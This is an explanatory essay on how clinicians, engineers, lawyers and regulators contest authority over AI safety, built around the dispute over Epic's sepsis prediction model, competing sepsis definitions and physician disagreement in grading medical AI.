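# Who decides whether a deployed AI system is safe: clinicians, engineers, lawyers and regulators

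## What does it mean for a profession to claim authority over AI safety?

Hospitals, car makers and law firms now use AI systems for work in which a mistake can seriously harm someone. Usually no single body decides whether such a system is safe enough to keep running. Doctors and nurses, the engineers who build and test the software, lawyers and courts, and government regulators each make part of the decision, and they ask for different kinds of proof. Sociologists have studied contests over this kind of authority for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their vocabulary fits AI safety fairly well.

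Software that predicts sepsis illustrates what it means for a profession to claim authority over AI safety. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many milder illnesses. Some hospitals therefore run a model that reads patients' records at short intervals and raises an alert when the risk looks high. One such product, from the records company Epic, became the subject of a public dispute.

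A nurse, a data scientist, a lawyer and a regulator would all say they are asking whether an AI tool is safe, but they are asking different questions. Suppose the tool sends an alert at three in the morning about a man recovering from bowel surgery. The nurse wants to know whether he is ill, and whether to wake a doctor after several alerts that came to nothing. The hospital's data scientist wants to know whether the model still performs as well on these patients as it did on those in its original test. The hospital's lawyer asks who will be held responsible if the staff ignore the alert and the man dies. The regulator asks whether the software counts as a medical device and, if so, whether its maker has shown that it is safe for its stated use.

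### The numbers in dispute

Much of the argument relies on four measures, which can be defined with an invented example. In this example, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 patients who do not have sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are therefore wrong, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity seem good.

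This happens because most patients do not have sepsis, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model would detect 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either. The model in the first example classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, while an alert that never fired would classify 950 correctly.

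The fourth measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), applies to the risk score behind the alert. It is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC summarizes performance across every possible alert threshold, so it does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses. This makes it useful to an engineer comparing two designs but much less useful to the nurse, because a model with exactly the sensitivity and specificity above could have an AUC anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

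### Jurisdiction

Choosing which of these numbers matters most partly means choosing who gets to judge. The standard account of such choices is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), which draws on the history of professions in England, France and America. Abbott's central term is jurisdiction, "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, by the sociologist Mark Carrigan). A profession has jurisdiction when others accept its claim to control a kind of work and to judge whether it is done well.

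Abbott argues that abstract knowledge distinguishes professions from other occupations, since even beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics. Medicine could take over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children because its concepts allowed doctors to redescribe all three as medical problems. Railway dispatchers, as Carrigan recounts from Abbott's book, had real expertise but never applied it beyond the railway, and their occupation declined with it. A specialist who can check only one company's sepsis alert would be in a similar position.

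Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Waring and Martin (2025), in *Muscling in and Making Space*, quote his plainer version, in which a profession claims to be able to classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. Judging a deployed AI system involves the same three tasks. Somebody must decide whether ten missed patients count as a malfunction or as the expected errors of an imperfect tool. Somebody must reason from the evidence to a cause, such as a faulty model, a badly chosen threshold or nurses who have stopped reading the alerts. Somebody must be able to retrain the model, switch it off, order a recall or award damages.

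Professions press their claims in three arenas: the workplace, the law and public opinion. Outright victory is rare, and Abbott described five kinds of partial settlement. One profession may work under another's control, or it may do the work while the other controls the underlying knowledge. The two may split the task into equal and interdependent parts, or serve different clients, or one may have only a right to advise. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) reviews 124 publications on a task that once belonged only to doctors. It identifies seven countries that had let nurses prescribe, on terms that ranged from independent prescribing to prescribing under a doctor's supervision. Doctors remained dominant in most of them. Nurses appeared to gain wider rights where the pressure for change came from a wish for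 efficiency, which suggests that cost, as well as proof of competence, can shift the boundary between professions.

On this account, we would expect each group to describe AI safety as the sort of problem it already knows how to solve: patient care for clinicians, measurement for engineers, duty and fault for lawyers, and product control for regulators. We would also expect established professions to give up the routine parts of evaluation but keep the final judgment. Something close to this has happened in English accounting and law firms. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) reports that professionals in these firms let AI and technologists take part in sorting documents and in the early analysis of a client's problem, but continued to interpret the results and choose what to do themselves.

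Waring and Martin found a similar pattern among geriatricians who sought a role in the surgical care of older people in English hospitals. Surgeons and anaesthetists resisted at first. The geriatricians made progress by showing that they could reduce medical risks, but most of the work they gained was before and after the operation, in tasks that the surgeons valued less. If hospital data scientists follow the same route, they will check models before installation and audit them afterwards, while clinicians continue to make the decisions at the bedside.

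Abbott's theory can show where professions will clash but not who will win. A later review of his book, also titled *The system of professions*, points out that the theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them. We can still describe where the four groups start from.

| Group | What it controls | Where its claim is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Professional licences and bedside decisions | The workplace, with licensing law behind it |
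| Engineers | The design of the system and the data used to test it | The workplace, chiefly the developer's own |
| Lawyers and courts | Liability when someone comes to harm | The law |
| Regulators | Access to the market | The law |

Each of these powers depends on something other than the group's own expertise. *Legal Regulation of Health Personnel* explains that in the United States, state licensing statutes set out what each health profession may do and what training its members need, so expertise in sepsis does not by itself entitle anyone to treat it. Liability affects the other groups' work even where the law is unsettled. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a consultant psychiatrist expects to be liable, as the clinician of record, for following bad AI advice, but does not know whether the hospital or the software company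 would be liable too. The lack of clear rules made clinicians in the study less willing to rely on AI recommendations.

Patients and the public hold none of the four powers. A patient can complain or sue, and in some countries a lay jury decides the case, but lawyers select the evidence and judges frame the question. In Abbott's scheme, the public is mainly an audience and does not set the test. Its opinion still matters, because he thought that American professions won legal protection by first winning public support.

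New groups may also claim authority over AI safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of companies that build the most advanced AI systems, with tiers of certification and special endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An oversight body, modelled on the American board that supervises company auditors, would draw many of its members from outside the AI and auditing industries to reduce the risk of capture by either one. This would-be profession is at an early stage, and engineers and regulators also claim the task its members would be accredited to do.

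### Boundary work

A group that wants jurisdiction has to persuade others that its knowledge is the relevant kind. Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work, meaning the arguments a group uses to mark its own knowledge as expert and that of others as not. His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian lecturer who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when his rival was the Church, but as theoretical and worth having for its own sake when his rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs had impressed the public. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866, he pressed for more fundamental research, but the board sided with the engineers, who already held the official posts. Tyndall resigned in protest in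 1882.

Gieryn found that groups used such arguments to expand into a rival's field, shut rivals out, or protect themselves from outside control. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The two sides also disagreed about who was fit to judge. The phrenologist George Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. His critic William Hamilton replied that untrained people could not follow the finer details, and demanded the name of one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Hamilton was right about phrenology, but experts can use the same argument about untrained people to keep patients out of a discussion of false alarms.

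The case closest to AI concerns blame. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against government limits on scientific communication, which some officials thought was helping the Soviet military. The panel distinguished the production of knowledge in universities from its use by industry and government, and blamed the problem on its use. A software maker can similarly argue that its model was sound and that the hospital running it chose the wrong threshold. Gieryn's work also suggests that the same company might present its alert to hospital buyers as a clinical advance but to a regulator as mere information for doctors.

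### Science made for regulators

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy and law, studied what happens when evidence has to support an official decision. Her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) contrasted ordinary research with "regulatory science", a term Mark Rushefsky had used in 1986 (Nerlich 2014). *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff 1993) sets out the contrast in a table. University researchers publish papers, answer to their peers and can wait for more data. Regulatory scientists work for government or industry, often leave their studies unpublished, face statutory deadlines and answer to legislators, courts and the press. Their evidence has to follow approved protocols and meet legal tests of sufficiency.

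All this makes regulatory evidence easy to attack. The important studies cross disciplines, so there is no agreed standard of quality, and the stakes give opponents strong reasons to challenge the assumptions. Jasanoff also noted that experts reading uncertain data bring in their own tolerance for different kinds of error. In the sepsis example, lowering the alert threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients and add to the 95 false alarms. How many wasted visits one caught case is worth can't be calculated from the test data, so advisers who recommend a threshold are making policy. This fits the book's main claim, which Jasanoff sums up in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, that advisers draw the line between science and policy in the course of giving advice rather than finding it already drawn.

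For AI, her account implies that disputes over evaluation will be frequent and hard to settle, and that handling them like trials will make them worse. She supported the second point with two reviews for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A panel on sulfites, a food preservative, heard consumers, industry and scientists at a public meeting, changed its mind about relying on warning labels, and recommended a partial ban that met no serious opposition. For the sweetener aspartame, three scientists sat as judges and heard other scientists as witnesses. They exposed the disagreements and asked for more tests on brain tumours, but the FDA approved the product for certain uses without waiting for the results. These two cases were chosen to illustrate her thesis and cannot prove it. The comparison with AI is also limited because AI systems, unlike food additives, can change with software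 updates.

### Is every safety dispute a turf fight?

Knowing who stands to gain from a claim about a sepsis alert does not settle whether the claim is true. The 95 false alarms are real whether a nurse counts them to defend her judgement or a rival vendor counts them to win a contract. Gieryn refused to call Tyndall a cynic, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Jasanoff likewise allowed for "honest" differences between molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists, who may disagree about what makes an experiment adequately controlled because they trained in different fields.

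Professions sometimes welcome AI that takes over part of their work. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 oncologists, radiographers and scientists at five English cancer centres. All used AI tools that outline healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation beam can avoid them. Drawing those outlines had been a core task for these professions, yet the staff were overwhelmingly positive about the tools, and one oncologist said that the service could no longer do without AI. This is consistent with Abbott's view that professions do well to pass on their routine work, and the oncologists still had to approve every outline. But radiologists in an earlier study, which Baeza and colleagues cite, saw diagnostic AI as a threat to their professional jurisdiction. This may be because reading scans is radiologists' main work, whereas outlining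 organs was a slow task that staff were glad to hand over in part.

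## What did the dispute over the Epic sepsis model show?

Epic's main product is the electronic record in which a hospital keeps its notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it, and Epic offered them a sepsis model that ran inside the same software. Hundreds of hospitals started using the model. Researchers had also built many sepsis models by then, but few hospitals had adopted them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals adopted the record vendors' models instead because the vendors could put an alert where clinicians would see it and link it to treatment.

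Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. The software gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it throughout the stay. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. The company reported to its customers an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

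Outsiders could do little to check that figure. Epic owned the model and shared the details only with its customers, and testing it also required the scores and records of thousands of patients, which only a customer would have. Researchers at the University of Michigan later complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", a line quoted in Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

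*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) came closest to an external validation, meaning a test on new patients and sites by people other than the model's maker. It did not fully qualify because one of its nine authors worked for Epic. The study, from Colorado, examined 8,206 hospitalizations at five hospitals and found an AUC of 0.73, which was below Epic's range but better than the 0.62 of the warning score the hospitals already used.

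### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. The health system had a licence for Epic's model, and Singh knew of no independent check on it. He and his colleagues carried one out. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019.

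To score the model, the researchers first needed a standard for deciding which patients had sepsis. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. By this standard, 2,552 hospitalizations, or about 7%, involved sepsis.

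The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%.

Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 181, of which 22 involved sepsis and 159 were false alarms. It missed the other 44 cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed a patient every time the model's score passed 6, to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have made 109 assessments for each case found.

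To see what the alerts would have added to ordinary care, Wong, Otles and colleagues also checked whether each patient with sepsis had received antibiotics no later than three hours after onset. Clinicians had treated 17 of the 22 flagged cases in time, which left about 5 in which an alert might have helped. They had also treated 60% of the cases the model missed in time. These figures imply that clinicians were late with about 23 of the 66 cases and that the model flagged only one in five of those. The hospital would have had to respond to 38 flagged patients for each late case among them.

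In an editorial accompanying the paper, Habib, Lin and Grant urged hospitals to use models that outsiders can inspect and to employ people who can test a model on the hospital's own patients, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on. In its view, a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag a broad group of patients, while ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one.

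This is a fair point about false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model worked well. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but it could not have reduced the 44 missed cases and would probably have added to them. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it covers every threshold. The set-up was also not wholly hypothetical, since Michigan's own operations committee chose a score of 6 as the alert threshold.

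Both sides also cited the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and clinicians did not treat in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues presented them as only 7% of all sepsis cases, while Epic described them as people whom the hospital might otherwise have missed. Whether 5 such patients per 1,000 justify 181 alerts depends on how much staff time a hospital can spare and how much harm unnecessary antibiotics do, and the study measured neither.

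Epic added that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but this did not extend to anyone else. It also said that the model had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the researchers compared these patients with patients from an earlier period and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff look harder for sepsis, they would have recorded more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no one's treatment improved.

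### Why the scores differed

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the company had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic counted patients as septic if hospitals billed them as septic, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

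Both choices make the correct label depend on what clinicians noticed. A case that no one recognized may never receive a code, and then it doesn't count as a miss for the model. In Singh's words, Epic had built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". Billing also varies between hospitals and departments. Epic's definition was still practical, because every hospital already has billing codes. The Colorado and Prisma studies also used diagnosis codes, and both produced a higher AUC than the Michigan study.

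The mix of patients also affects the model's measured performance. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to distinguish from their other conditions. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, which tend to occur together. Even so, the result suggests that a large academic hospital such as Michigan's was a hard place to test the model, and that the model might have performed better at a community hospital.

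### Was the model reading doctors' suspicions?

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture. The model's score rises sharply at half past twelve, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at one. An evaluation that includes every score up to one o'clock will count this as a correct prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, almost the same as in the 2021 study. They then removed every score that came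 after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The AUC dropped to 0.47, no better than chance, and the model flagged only one in five cases. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as she put it in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. The Colorado study had earlier hinted at the problem when it found that the score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test.

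Part of the drop occurred because a record holds less information early in a stay, which makes any model less accurate. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing that clinicians had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so Epic's reliance on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, as reflected in their orders, may account for less than half of its decline. The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis often stayed for days, which gave their scores more time to rise. Whatever the cause of the drop, the first version of Epic's model gave Michigan's staff almost no warning that they did not already have.

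### The revised model

All of these results concern the first version. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for its article *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper's publication did not prompt the work. Customers received the new version in 2022. Epic replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition published in 2016, and noted that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model. It also replaced the regression formula with a large set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients' data.

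The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found in its own tests. The old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only the new version's scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

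False alarms remain a problem, and their number varies widely between hospitals. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of cases. Per 1,000 encounters, that works out to about 25 cases caught and 160 false alarms at Michigan, and about 11 and 40 at MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

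The study also left some patients out. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded patients who became septic in that hour before having a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site. The study also missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because the researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that required both a culture order and antibiotics. Singh, who had criticized Epic for relying on what clinicians recognized, also co-wrote this study, but that problem is hard to avoid when researchers have to find sepsis by searching records.

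There was also a risk of circularity because the alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They found an AUC of 0.89 on Sepsis-3. The AUC did not fall when they removed scores that came after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed scores that came after the first lactate order. The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, though perhaps it still depends on them to some extent.

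### One model, many scores

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same model on the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 produced 5,832 cases, the CDC's surveillance definition 3,881, and a definition based on Medicare's rule for judging hospital quality 2,366. The AUC was highest on the Medicare definition, even though the team had trained the model on Sepsis-3. But alerts were more often right under Sepsis-3, with a positive predictive value of 11% against 7%, partly because it counts more patients as septic. A hospital that wanted the model to look good could decide which measure to report and then choose the definition that gave the best result on it.

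The unit of analysis matters even more. Most of the studies above take the highest score from each patient's stay and test whether it was higher in patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, using the new version without local retraining. The researchers then judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and false alarms rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell almost to chance. An early false alarm could silence a later correct alert.

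| What the researchers varied | Highest AUC | Middle AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window, first version (Kamran and colleagues) | 0.87, all scores up to discharge | 0.62, scores before sepsis criteria | 0.47, scores before any related order |
| Definition of sepsis, new version (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.94, Medicare rule | 0.89, Sepsis-3 | 0.85, CDC surveillance |
| Unit of analysis, new version (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86, one peak score per patient | 0.62, hour by hour | 0.53, hour by hour with muting |

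Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates a model's performance. It ignores false alarms that occur long before a septic patient falls ill, and patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. But their hourly figure may be unusually low. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they assessed individual scores over the same eight-hour horizon. Retraining on local patients could explain some of the gap, and so could averaging separate hourly results, which ignores whether a model gives higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

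Each method suits a different user. A manager listing patients to watch needs to know who will develop sepsis at some point in the stay, while a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether it is worth acting on now. The hourly figures are closer to what the nurse needs.

### What each side could prove

The Michigan researchers showed convincingly how the alert performed in their own hospitals. They had the scores, the records and the expertise to choose a definition of sepsis and defend it. They could not show that the model was equally poor everywhere, and the later range of 0.65 to 0.84 for the same version suggests that it was not. Their paper's warning about sepsis care "on a national level" therefore went further than data from one health system could support.

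Epic could show that its scores tracked the diagnoses hospitals billed for, but not that those diagnoses were the right target. Its later switch to Sepsis-3 makes the original choice harder to defend. Epic also did not show that the model saved lives, which would take a comparison of similar patients treated with and without the alerts, ideally in a randomized trial. Neither side had such a comparison in 2021, and the 2026 studies did not measure deaths prevented.

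The dispute made outside testing more common. A review by researchers at Northwell Health in New York included 22 external validation studies of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025 and covering 2.3 million patients, TechTarget reported. But testing still lagged behind sales. The new sepsis model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, and the first test across several health systems didn't appear until February 2026. Four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

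## Why do experts disagree about the right answer to test against?

Every accuracy figure in the Epic dispute depended on a decision about which patients had sepsis. A model's reference standard is the set of answers researchers score it against. For some models, those answers come from the hospital record. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a calculator that estimates a surgical patient's risk of death or complications. Its predictions are easy to check because the record shows who died.

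Sepsis is harder to diagnose because no laboratory test confirms it. A doctor has to decide whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the infection is the cause. When these diagnoses are the standard for testing a model, any mistake in them distorts the model's score. If the model flags a septic patient whom the doctor labeled as free of sepsis, the test counts the correct alert as a false alarm.

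### How sepsis came to have several definitions

In 1991 two American societies, representing chest physicians and critical care specialists, agreed on the first standard definition of sepsis. It required an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. They called sepsis with organ failure "severe sepsis". According to *Immune Mechanisms Underlying Susceptibility to Endotoxin Shock in Aged Hosts*, doctors liked the criteria because they were a simple screen that let them start treatment promptly, and researchers liked them as a way to choose patients for trials.

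The criteria are so broad that, read literally, they classify a person with a cold who has just run upstairs as having sepsis. Five American and European societies met again in 2001 and noted that the same signs occur without infection, but they kept most of the scheme. They also conceded that there was no "gold standard" for calibrating the criteria.

The American critical care society and its European counterpart published the third version, Sepsis-3, in 2016. It made organ dysfunction, which had previously marked severe sepsis, a requirement for sepsis itself. *Getting a consensus* (Machado, Assunção and colleagues, 2016) explains that doctors now look for a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the function of six organ systems. Sepsis-3 no longer requires signs of inflammation, and it drops the term "severe sepsis".

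According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, the task force chose that test after examining 1.3 million patient encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania, including 148,907 patients with suspected infection. In intensive care, SOFA predicted death in hospital better than the old signs of inflammation did. A more elaborate score did equally well, but the task force preferred SOFA because it was simpler. This gave Sepsis-3 a firmer basis in data than its predecessors had, but the data showed which infected patients were likely to die, not which actually had sepsis. If doctors treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient will never count as a case, which is a problem for software meant to give early warning.

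Meanwhile Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, had adopted its own definition. Its quality measure SEP-1, which took effect in October 2015, checks whether hospitals give septic patients a set series of tests and treatments. Medicare justified the measure by citing evidence of fewer deaths, less organ failure, shorter stays and lower costs. SEP-1 defines severe sepsis as infection with two of the old signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, and Medicare kept this definition when Sepsis-3 appeared a few months later.

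Two further definitions serve administrative purposes. Epic's first definition was based on billing codes, which hospitals use to claim payment. The CDC's surveillance definition applies fixed criteria to electronic records, so that changes in how doctors diagnose or hospitals bill are not mistaken for changes in the disease.

| Definition | Who backed it | What makes a patient a case | Main purpose |
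|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 2001 conferences | Medical societies, at first only American | Infection and two signs of inflammation | Screening and choosing trial patients |
| SEP-1 (2015) | Medicare | Infection, two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction | Judging hospitals' care |
| Sepsis-3 (2016) | American and European critical care societies | Infection and a SOFA rise of two points | Finding infected patients at high risk of death |
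| Billing codes | Hospitals and insurers | A recorded diagnosis | Payment |
| Surveillance definition | CDC | Fixed criteria in the electronic record | Counting cases over time |

The choice can change what happens to a patient. Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart (2017), in *Sepsis Definitions*, describe a 55-year-old man with a fever, a fast pulse, a urinary infection and a high lactate level, but normal blood pressure. Under Medicare's rule he was in septic shock and had to receive more than four litres of fluid. Under international treatment guidelines from 2012 he had severe sepsis, and under Sepsis-3 he did not have sepsis at all. The three emergency physicians, who opposed Medicare's rule, based the Sepsis-3 result on a short bedside screen instead of the full SOFA score. The full score would probably have given the same result, because it does not include lactate and the man's other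 blood results were unremarkable. The physicians thought that most clinicians, whatever label they used, would give him antibiotics and fluids and admit him.

The older definitions still affect practice. Germany's 2025 *S3 guideline on sepsis* unanimously endorses Sepsis-3, but states that much of the evidence behind its advice comes from patients selected under the earlier criteria.

### How often doctors agree on the same patient

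Doctors apply the same definition differently, so settling on one would not end the disagreement. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to about 575 physicians. The survey was completed by 94, most of them intensive care specialists. Each case covered the whole hospital stay, so nobody had to guess how the illness would develop. The physicians could classify each case as septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, inflammation alone or none of these.

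In the control case, a patient with bacteria in the blood died of multiple organ failure, and all but one of the 94 physicians called it severe sepsis or septic shock. They disagreed sharply about the other four cases. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock and 30% chose none of the labels.

Rhee and colleagues summarized the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement a group would reach by luck:

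kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The survey's simplest split is between severe sepsis or shock and anything milder. On that split, two physicians picked at random would have agreed on a case about 61% of the time. The group chose the severe label in 53% of its answers, and two people choosing it at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The physicians' agreement was therefore about 11 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.23.

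Kappa was 0.29 with all five labels and fell to 0.11 without the control case. Rhee and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as poor agreement. The 45 physicians who felt strongly confident in using the definitions agreed with one another no more than the rest did, with a kappa of 0.28.

The physicians gave written reasons for 172 of the milder labels, and only one misstated the definition, so ignorance does not explain the result. In about half, the physician accepted that the patient had an infection but thought the organ damage was absent or too slight to count. In most of the others, the physician doubted the infection or blamed the organ failure on something else. The Sepsis-3 definition, published a few months after the survey, leaves both judgments to the doctor. The same variation affects billing codes, because each code starts with a clinician's diagnosis.

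Only 17% of the physicians contacted completed the survey, and nine in ten of those who did worked at academic hospitals. Five cases are also too few to represent the full range of patients on a ward, and a different mix of easy and hard cases would have produced a different kappa. Still, respondents rated the cases as very or extremely realistic in 74% of their answers. Disagreement about sepsis also seems to be long-standing. In *An international sepsis survey* (Poeze, Ramsay and colleagues, 2004), a telephone survey of 1,058 physicians, fewer than one in five gave a consistent definition of sepsis, according to Rhee and colleagues.

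Other specialties have similar trouble. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. It also cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice gave the same diagnosis both times in only 53% of cases.

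### When the answer is a paragraph

A chatbot's reply to a medical question is harder to check than a sepsis alert, which is either on or off. The reply runs to several paragraphs, and many different replies could be acceptable, so the reference standard is usually a clinician's opinion of the reply. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of this kind. It consists of health conversations and criteria for judging replies, such as whether the chatbot tells someone with an emergency to go to hospital or asks for missing details.

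OpenAI checked the grading by having physicians decide whether particular replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians. Two physicians graded almost every pairing of a reply with a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The two researchers also quote OpenAI's own analysis, which put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. As a grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

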